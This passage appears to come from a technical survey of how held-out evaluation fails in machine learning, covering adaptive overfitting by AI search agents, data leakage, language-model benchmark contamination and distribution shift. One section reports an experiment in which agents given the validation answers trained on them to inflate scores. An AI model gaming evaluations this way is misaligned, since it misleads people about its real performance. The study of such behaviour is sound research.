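The aim was to predict the scores of new models, so the validation set had only six cases, one per model, despite the 107 tasks. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 of those tasks, and many of those choices will reproduce six known averages almost perfectly by chance. The rotation kept each model out of one round of fitting, but the agent had all six models' results and revised its method after seeing how well the previous version had predicted them.

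The experiment shows that an error close to zero on the validation models was no evidence of improvement. The search may not have made the method worse, though, because the small rise from 3.90 to 4.00 was measured on only one test model and could easily be chance.

### Short descriptions of successful strategies

Bertran and colleagues tested one explanation for the milder results, that successful machine learning strategies usually have short descriptions. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final strategy may consist of only a familiar type of network, a few training settings and a way of preparing the data. If so, the final model depends on much less information about the held-out cases than the agent received.

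Their experiment covered eight datasets, including census records, photographs, text and artificial gene measurements. All the agents were instances of the language model Claude Opus. They used the following procedure for each dataset.

1. One agent searches for a good model. It can request the validation score of anything it trains, but can't see the validation cases.
2. Each time it sets a new record, another agent reads the record of the search and writes a description of the winning strategy, at most 32 or 64 tokens long.
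3. A third agent receives only the description and the training data, and builds a model.
4. The program compares the third agent's model with the original on the validation set.

A reproduction counted as successful if its validation score was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the original's. With descriptions of 32 tokens, 38 of 41 reproductions succeeded. Doubling the length to 64 tokens gave the same number of successes. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

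The descriptions contained useful information. On the six datasets where Bertran and colleagues tested a blank description, the third agent did about as well as the first agent's earliest attempt and never came close to the later ones. In a separate test with a language-modelling strategy that involved about 30 unusual choices, descriptions could be as short as 16 tokens without hurting performance. Performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, which was too short to include some important choices, such as how much text to process in each training step.

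This is good evidence that the agents' main gains didn't come from peculiarities of the validation set, but the 5% allowance would hide an ordinary validation–test gap of one or two points. If the original model has an accuracy of 94%, a reproduction can be 4.7 points worse and still succeed. The first agent's scores on the validation set and on a separate held-out set stayed close together on all eight datasets, which is more direct evidence.

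The description-length bound also gives only a weak guarantee. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, a 32-token description can carry more than 500 bits, which gives a 95% margin of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 validation cases and 6 points on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats all strings of tokens, including meaningless ones, as equally likely. The bound also applies directly only to the reproduced model, not to the model that the first agent built.

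Another reason for caution is that a short description like "VGG-style CNN" is sufficient only because the reader already knows about networks of that type. Researchers developed much of that knowledge by testing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, so some information about those test sets may have reached the agents through the literature. The artificial gene dataset is a better test in this respect because no literature on it existed, and all four reproductions on that dataset succeeded.

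### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also restricted the searching agent's feedback to one bit per submission, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. This is like the Ladder, but without the rounded scores.

On all eight datasets, agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw the full scores when tested on separate held-out data. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough that the exact score hardly mattered.

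The theory gives a useful guarantee for this search, which allowed at most 50 submissions and stopped after seven records. The first submission always sets a record, so the other six can be arranged in about 14 million ways among the remaining 49 submissions, or 24 bits of information. With 5,000 validation cases, the 95% margin for the seventh record is 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for 50 models fixed in advance. For CIFAR-10, where accuracy was about 94%, a sharper calculation that uses the model's actual accuracy reduces the 4.7-point margin to about 2.5 points.

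On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins. On some datasets the margins were narrow enough to prove that the last model was better than earlier ones. Unlike the reproduction test, this guarantee applies to the searching agent's own models.

### When agents could see the answers

Bertran and colleagues tried to make agents overfit, to check that their reproduction test could fail. They gave the agents the labelled validation cases and told them that their only objective was to maximise validation accuracy. For several datasets they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 pictures to 200, with 10% of the labels wrong.

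The agents trained on the validation cases, either by adding them to the training data or by fitting the finished model to them. Of 102 records, 38 counted as overfitted because their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on separate held-out data. None of these 38 could be reproduced to within 5% from a 128-token description, and neither could 6 of the 64 that did not count as overfitted.

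This shows that the test can detect gross overfitting, but the result was almost certain in advance. The agent that tried to reproduce the results had no validation cases, so it couldn't have trained on them however long its description was. The overfitting also differed from the kind people worry about on leaderboards, where they see scores one at a time but never the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether short descriptions would expose a strategy that had slowly adapted to hundreds of scores.

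### Why reuse is often harmless

Short descriptions are one of several explanations for the mild results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proposes another, that competing models tend to fail on the same cases. This explanation fits the stable rankings on ImageNet well, but the similarity depends on what people submit, so it gives no protection against an agent that tries very different models or an attacker who submits random labels.

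A third explanation is the number of classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes. Learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but rules out only one possibility in a thousand when there are 1,000. The scores of random guesses also vary much less with more classes. On 10,000 cases, their standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points with two classes and 0.03 with 1,000, so an attacker gains much less from picking out guesses that happen to score well.

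Schneider and colleagues found less overtuning on problems with many classes than on two-class problems, and note that this agrees with the theory. But they scored the two-class problems by ROC AUC and the others by log loss, so the choice of score may explain part of the difference. Having many classes also can't be the only reason for low overfitting, because the agents in the experiments of Bertran and colleagues didn't noticeably overfit even the census and film-review datasets, which had only two classes.

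Zrnic and Hardt suggested, also in 2019, that real analysts overfit less than the worst case because of how they think. For example, analysts pay most attention to recent results or stay close to where they started. An analyst who works this way doesn't combine thousands of old scores, as the boosting attack does.

Short descriptions seem to be the most general of these explanations because they also explain why the attacks work. A boosting attack ends in a vote that depends on thousands of separate bits, which no short description can replace. But how short a description has to be depends on the amount of held-out data. Naming one set of 32 tasks out of 107 takes only about 91 bits, less than a typical 32-token description can hold. This was still far too much for the search by Aggarwal and colleagues, which had six held-out models.

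The small number of submissions that agents made may be a simpler and sufficient explanation for many of the agent experiments. With 100 submissions and 5,000 two-class validation cases, even a deliberate boosting attack would raise the score by only 4.5 points. An agent trying to build a good model should gain much less by accident.

### Mild and severe cases

The clearest difference between the examples of mild and severe overfitting is the amount of held-out data. In the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues, the classification agents had 5,000 to 50,000 validation cases. The tuning searches with the most overtuning had as few as 100, and the failed search for a task-selection method had six. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is about 0.3 percentage points with 20,000 cases and 4 points with 100. Most improvements from tuning are smaller than 4 points, so the result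 of a search with 100 validation cases depends largely on luck.

Flexible candidates make the problem worse when data are scarce. CatBoost overtuned far more often than elastic net on the same datasets, presumably because its settings give it more ways to fit the validation cases by chance. The way of scoring matters too. Agents that used their own validation code did much worse than agents whose candidates all faced the same hidden cases, even though there was little sign of overfitting in the usual sense. Direct access to the held-out answers is the most dangerous condition, since an agent told to maximise the score can then simply train on them. (An agent that can change the scoring program itself poses a different problem.)

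The number of submissions could become important as agents get faster. With 10,000 submissions instead of 100, the boosting attack would reach 87% accuracy on the same 5,000 two-class cases without being able to predict anything. None of the agent experiments described here made nearly that many submissions, so they don't show whether an honest search of that length would overfit as little as the shorter ones did.

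## Leakage: held-out data that were not held out

A held-out score can be misleading even the first time it is computed, if information about the held-out cases reached the model during development. Such leakage occurs mainly when developers prepare the data or choose variables before the split, put copies of a case or closely related cases on both sides of it, or use information from after the prediction date. A language model's training text may also include the test questions.

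Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together had found errors in 329 papers, with leakage in every field. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews had checked only the papers, not the code.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and 20% of the held-out cases are copies of training cases. A lookup table gets every copy right and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. On new cases it would score 50%.

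More generally, if a share d of the held-out cases are copies, a model that remembers its training cases and has a true accuracy of a will score

d + (1 − d)a

This score is too high by d(1 − a), so the weakest models gain most. The lookup table gains 10 points, while a model with a true accuracy of 80% gains 4. Leakage can also change which candidate is selected. A model with a true accuracy of 83% that has not memorised any individual cases would score 83% and rank below the 80% model, which scores 84%. Collecting more held-out cases in the same way wouldn't help, because the share of copies would stay the same.

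Researchers can prevent this leakage by removing copies before splitting the data, or by keeping all copies of a case on the same side of the split. They sometimes create the copies themselves by duplicating cases of a rare class to balance the data. If they do this before the split, some of the duplicates end up in the held-out set.

### Preparing the data too early

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between preparation steps that treat each case separately and those that estimate something from the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm of a variable before the split is harmless because it treats each case separately. Filling in missing values with the variable's average before the split causes leakage, because an average over all the cases contains information about the held-out ones.

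Computing an average over all the data usually leaks little about the held-out cases, but using all the data to choose variables can leak a lot. Suppose we have 100 cases, each with a label set by a coin flip and 1,000 variables of pure noise. We pick the 20 variables most strongly related to the label across all 100 cases, then split the data into 80 cases for training and 20 for testing. A classifier that adds up the 20 variables, each with the sign of its relation to the label in the training set, will score about 88% on the held-out cases, although its true accuracy is 50%.

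The fix is to split the data first and treat every step that learns from the data as part of the procedure. In cross-validation, this means choosing the variables anew for each fold, using only that fold's training cases. The average held-out score in the example then falls to 50%. Sauer and colleagues add that people often try several ways of preparing the data and keep whichever gives the best score, without realising that this is a form of tuning and needs a separate test set.

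Such errors can determine which method a field prefers. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four studies in which complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old linear method. One study had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and one had used variables that were stand-ins for civil war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four studies. They found the errors by examining the code and data, and say that nobody could have caught them by reading the papers.

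### Related cases, giveaway clues and later information

Training and test cases can share information without being copies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, with images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. A model could score well by recognising the patient, which would not help it with new patients. Splitting the data by group prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. When nearby places or times resemble each other, block cross-validation holds out whole regions or periods for the same reason.

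The right split depends on how people will use the model. If they will use it only on new images of patients who are already in the training data, splitting by patient makes the test harder than the real task.

Splitting the data doesn't help if a variable reveals the answer. One study used prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure, which a doctor would normally diagnose before prescribing them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives subtler examples from Kaggle. In a contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio recordings, the organisers had processed the files in order of class, so the timestamps revealed each file's class. The artificial signals also had lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny but detectable difference in their averages.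 Preventing this kind of leakage requires checking that each piece of information will be available in the same form when the model is in use.

When the task is to predict the future, the training data should come from before the test period, and a gap between the two may also be necessary. For example, if the task is to predict how a share price will change over the next 30 days, the answer to a training case from the week before the test period depends on prices inside that period. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends such gaps, called embargo windows, and a strict publication cutoff for the training text in each round of testing.

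### Test questions in the training text

People who test a language model usually can't retrain it with a better split, but they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them than on the original questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for leakage from GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic problems. They hired people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new set was probably no harder. Yet some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at nearly every size. Models that gave the old test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised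 the old problems.

The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% can gain at most 5 points by memorising every question. Models with large drops could often still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved more than half of them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how the effect of contamination depends on the number of copies of the test set in the training data. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and solutions from the mathematics benchmark MATH to web text. They then trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and number of copies.

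Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test problems solved about as few of them as models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies (about 2% of the largest model's training text), scores jumped to near their maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the models solved at most 0.04%, however many copies they had trained on. The gains came from memorisation. However, models this small could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so the experiment can't show how contamination combines with real mathematical ability.

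The models' loss on the reference solutions was much more sensitive than their share of correct answers. With a single copy in the training text, almost all the models had a lower loss than the researchers estimated for a clean model with unlimited computing power. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from five small models, but the result suggests that a test set can influence a model well before the share of correct answers rises noticeably.

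The difference arises because a model that relies on memory has to reproduce a whole solution. If it samples each token according to its probability and gives each remembered token a probability of 99%, it completes a 200-token solution only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Random sampling therefore easily disrupts memorised answers. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 (always picking the most likely token) to 1 roughly halved scores at low doses but cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high doses.

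Smaller amounts of leaked data can matter when the answers are short. Zhang and Stadie (*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026) reanalysed the Hubble experiment, in which other researchers had added question-answering benchmarks to a model's training text. Adding one copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

The effect of contamination depends on the rest of a model's training as well as on how many copies of the test problems it saw. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. Fine-tuning (further training) on MATH's official training problems reduced the loss on the test problems for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of them, but increased it for models that had seen more, apparently because they forgot some of the memorised solutions. So we couldn't work out how much a model's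 score is inflated even from a complete list of its training documents.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of its questions, for example by training it on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it malpractice, but it makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. It isn't leakage, because the model learns nothing about the particular held-out cases.

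Researchers tested 56 models on GSM8k and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models trained after November 2023 scored 19 points higher on GSM8k and 7 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computation. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8k and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

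Memorised test questions probably weren't the main reason for the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer. The newer models had a large advantage when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If they had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

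Testing on new questions, like those in GSM1k, can't reveal this kind of preparation, because a model that has practised the task will also do well on new questions of the same type. The score is accurate for someone who needs exactly that task done, but misleading as a measure of general ability or of how efficiently a developer used computing power.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training set before comparing them. When they did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between benchmark rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on 88% of pairs on average instead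 of 76%.

This is a good way to choose a model that you're going to fine-tune anyway. It's less suitable for choosing one to use as it is, since a model that could be the best after fine-tuning may be mediocre without it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The method requires a training set for each task and the ability to fine-tune every model. The largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters. The method also doesn't guarantee that a model will forget test questions it has already seen, so it doesn't replace checks for contamination.

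### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code repositories. In each one, a model has to fix a reported problem, and a program then tests the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests rejected many correct fixes because they required particular details that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for.

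The engineers reviewed only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate they found doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. If they were all impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

The faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. One task required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have such a parameter. A model that wasn't trained on the later version could write a good fix and still fail. On tasks like this, selecting the highest score favours models that were trained on the answer.

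To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI had given GPT-5 the correct fix, so it used another model to check that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. The results are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how many points each model gained from this, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models had seen and had no comparison set of tasks that they couldn't have seen. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

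### Newly written questions

The obvious fix is to write new questions and keep them secret. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. On this view, a private test can be used only about once, and the field should rely on a steady supply of new tasks, such as those in competitions. This rule is stricter than most testing requires, since a developer who receives test questions through a commercial service may never train on them. But outsiders usually can't check whether the developer has, so a few GSM1k problems were kept in reserve.

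Fresh questions make it harder to compare models tested at different times. If this year's model scores 3 points higher than last year's on a different set of 500 questions, the new set may just be easier. Running the older model on the new questions solves this only if that model is still available and the questions were not in its training text. Sculley and colleagues accept losing exact reproducibility to get a more trustworthy score.

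### Future events as held-out data

An event that hasn't happened yet can't be in a model's training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats predictions about unresolved questions as the ideal test of forecasting. The answers can take months or years to arrive, so researchers usually run backtests instead, in which a model predicts past events as if from an earlier date.

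Knowing that a question has already been resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is known in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

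Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a similar problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

Search engines are another source of leaks. Web pages change without getting a new date, and today's ranking methods reflect what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, articles about the city's virology institute were prominent. Searching a fixed archive of old pages with a method that doesn't depend on later knowledge is safer but may find less.

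A model's training data may also include information about events after its stated cutoff, because developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users, not as guarantees. The model's release date is a safer limit. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to use only what was known by a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably date the information they have learned.

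Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's forecasts for events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can fail. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. A model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later events even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie also proved that no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can separate this effect from leakage.

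They also calculate how much a partial memory helps. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error falls by a proportion of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Leakage that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome removes 75% of its squared error. For example, if leakage raised the forecast for an event that happened from 60% to 80%, the squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.04.

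One of their remedies is to look for a sudden change at the cutoff, since knowledge gained without leakage should fade gradually. To test this, they trained two copies of a model on the same articles about past events, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. The method detected a clear jump for the copy trained with the outcomes and no significant jump for the other.

Tests of four leading models at their own cutoffs found a significant jump only for GPT-5.5. That result is tentative because it relies on 60 questions before the cutoff and appeared only in a comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time. A comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump that was not significant. The tests could also have missed moderate leakage in the other three models.

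Predictions about real future events avoid all these leaks, but they may provide fewer independent cases than there are questions. Fifty questions about American policy may all depend on one election, so a model that guesses the winner can do well on most of them by luck. A model that can read the current odds on a prediction market can also match human forecasters by copying the odds.

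## When the cases met in use differ from the held-out data

A held-out set measures expected error only on the source it was drawn from, so it can mislead even when it is large, independent and free of leakage. A hospital may buy a new scanner after testing a model, or a shop may attract different customers. Researchers call this difference between the held-out data and the cases met in use a distribution shift. Whether a model generalises robustly depends on the kind of shift.

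### Kinds of shift

The usual classification depends on which part of the relation between inputs and answers changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The probability of each answer for a given input | A clinic starts seeing older patients |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | The inputs that go with each answer | A disease spreads, with the same symptoms |
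| Concept shift | The probability of each answer for a given input | Sometimes the inputs | A phrase stops being a sign of spam |

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct. Suppose 90% of the held-out patients are under 65. Model A predicts correctly for 95% of these younger patients and 60% of the older ones, while model B predicts correctly for 90% of both groups. Model A is more accurate on the held-out data, with 91.5% against 90%. But if half the patients in use are older, A's accuracy falls to 77.5% while B's stays at 90%.

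We can work this out without any new labels. We give each older patient a weight of 5 in the held-out average, because older patients are five times as common in use, and each younger patient a weight of 5/9. The weighted scores are 77.5% for A and 90% for B, so we now choose B. Weighting makes the scores noisier, about as noisy as if we had 360 held-out patients instead of 1,000. It also can't help if the held-out set contains no older patients.

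A similar weighting corrects for label shift if we know how common each answer will be in use. Neither method works for concept shift, because the relation between inputs and answers in the held-out cases no longer holds in use.

### A shortcut that predicts better than the cause

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis. The ink would be no use in a clinic where the network examines a lesion before any doctor does.

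In a simplified version, half of all lesions are cancerous. In both the training and the held-out data, a lesion's shape indicates the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, and an ink mark does so in 95%. For a given diagnosis, errors in the two clues are independent. One candidate model uses only shape, the causal feature, and another uses only ink, the shortcut. The selected model is then used at a new clinic, where staff mark half of all lesions at random.

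| Source of the cases | Shortcut | Causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the held-out data | 95% | 90% |
| Ink unrelated to the diagnosis | 50% | 90% |
| Ink right in only 5% of cases | 5% | 90% |

Selecting on the held-out score usually picks the candidate that relies on the shortcut, and more held-out data from the same source makes this choice more likely. The causal candidate scores better by chance in about 9% of trials with 100 held-out cases, but in only about one in 100,000 trials with 1,000 cases.

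Giving the model both features doesn't help either. When they disagree, the odds in the original data are 19 to 9 in favour of the ink, so the most accurate rule always follows the ink. A learning system that found the best possible predictor for its source would learn the shortcut.

General theory guarantees little here. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) summarise the standard results, under which a model's accuracy can't change by more than some measure of the distance between the two sources. One such measure is total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two sources. It is 0.45 in our example, so no model can lose more than 45 points of accuracy. This bound is the same for the shortcut, which loses all 45 points, as for the causal feature, which loses none.

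The shortcut is the better choice for someone who will use the model almost entirely in clinics like the original one. If the ink is uninformative in a fraction m of the cases met in use and as informative as before in the rest, the shortcut's accuracy is (95 − 45m)%, which is below 90% only if m is more than 1/9.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of a harsher shift, in which a colour agreed with the label in up to 98% of training cases and the association was reversed in the test data. At 98% agreement, a model trained in the ordinary way classified about 14% of test cases correctly, while the accuracy of a model given only shape stayed near 85%.

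### Equal scores and different behaviour

In the ink example, the held-out score favours the wrong candidate. Candidates can also get similar held-out scores but behave very differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance.

In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.1 both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. Both versions predict held-out days from the early epidemic equally well, but the first implies that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second implies 1.5%.

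D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on the pixelated versions were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies differed by about 11 points.

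This spread is too large to come from the choice of test pictures, since with 50,000 pictures the chance error is only about 0.2 points. Ordinary accuracy didn't help predict which copies would do well on the altered pictures, so anyone who used it to choose among the 50 was in effect choosing their robustness to pixelation at random.

How much the copies of a network vary depends on how the new images differ from the held-out data. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation of the copies' scores was only 0.2 points. A larger network first trained on 300 million pictures did much better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5%, but its copies still varied far more on some altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

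Underspecification is in one way easier to deal with than a shortcut, because we can choose the more robust of two models without giving up accuracy on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which score models on data designed to check a particular behaviour. But they found that how well a model did on one kind of altered picture was not reliably related to how well it did on another. A model chosen for doing well on pixelated pictures may be no better than average on blurred ones, so the stress test has to resemble the shift we expect.

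### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

If the training data come from several sources, we may be able to learn which features work in all of them. Researchers call each source a domain, and they call the attempt to predict well in a new domain "domain generalisation". For example, a program might learn to recognise animals in photos from cameras at three locations and then have to recognise them in photos from a fourth.

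*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) pointed out that researchers had proposed many methods for domain generalization without agreeing on how to choose the settings. Some researchers didn't report how they chose theirs, so they may have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

They built a test program called DomainBed and used it to compare ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data, with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each method tried 20 random settings for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. They selected settings in three ways:

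- **Training domains:** hold out some cases from each training domain, and choose the setting with the best score on all of them together. This assumes that the target domain resembles the training domains.
- **Left-out domain:** leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others and score the model on the one left out. This assumes that the training and target domains are draws from one population of domains.
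- **Target domain:** choose the setting with the best score on labelled cases from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as a reference point, because the target is supposed to be unseen.

These are the average accuracies on the target domains:

| Validation data | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Left-out domain | 63.8% | 64.7% |
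| Target domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way the settings were chosen. Validating on a left-out domain did worst, although it seems closest to the real task. Most of the difference came from a single dataset, Coloured MNIST. Without it, ordinary training scores 69.5% with validation on the training domains and 68.7% with validation on a left-out domain.

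Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut to the label. Colour and label are strongly related in two of its three domains, and the relation is reversed in the third. When one domain is the target, validating on a left-out domain leaves only one domain for training and one for scoring, which is a very small sample of domains.

On the same dataset, the choice of validation data made a large difference to invariant risk minimisation, one of the specialised methods. This method looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected its settings on the target domain, it reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. When they selected on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, slightly below ordinary training's 52.0%. The search had found much better settings, but validation on the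 training domains didn't lead to their selection.

### After DomainBed

Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat on these benchmarks, though there is less agreement about why. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which no specialised method was consistently better than ordinary training.

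The benchmarks may contain the wrong shifts. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a later benchmark, NICO++, measured covariate and concept shift separately, which showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods suit datasets such as Coloured MNIST, where a simple shortcut's relation to the label changes strongly. The shifts in most DomainBed datasets are subtler and involve many features at once.

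Even when the shortcut is simple, the advantage of invariant risk minimisation over ordinary training can be small. In one test on a version of Coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimisation scored 72% on shifted data after training on 500 cases, and ordinary training scored 69%. With 2,000 cases, the scores were 91% and 90%. Ordinary training presumably improved because more data let it learn the digits' shapes well enough not to depend on colour. More data can't help in this way in the ink example, because the causal feature remains the weaker predictor however much data we have.

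One problem with the DomainBed protocol is that, for most datasets, the networks had already trained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't address such pretraining, and warns against leaking information about the test domain. When the target domain is photographs, a pretrained network has already seen a million photographs. Some of ordinary training's success may therefore come from the pretraining data.

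### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

If the models that scored best on ordinary held-out data were also the best under shift, we could select models in the usual way and just expect more errors in use. This pattern held on the new ImageNet test set described earlier, and Miller and colleagues looked for it in a much wider range of data.

In "Accuracy on the Line" (2021), Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary held-out data and on shifted data. They converted each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. When they plotted the two converted accuracies against each other, many of the plots were almost straight lines. The share of the variation explained by a line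 (R²) was 0.995 for a new CIFAR-10 test set and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years.

Miller and colleagues show how a straight line can arise in a simple two-class problem. The inputs have d dimensions and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a vector of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Suppose a linear classifier with weights θ has an ordinary accuracy that converts to z. After the shift, its accuracy converts to

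z′ = (α/γ)z + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

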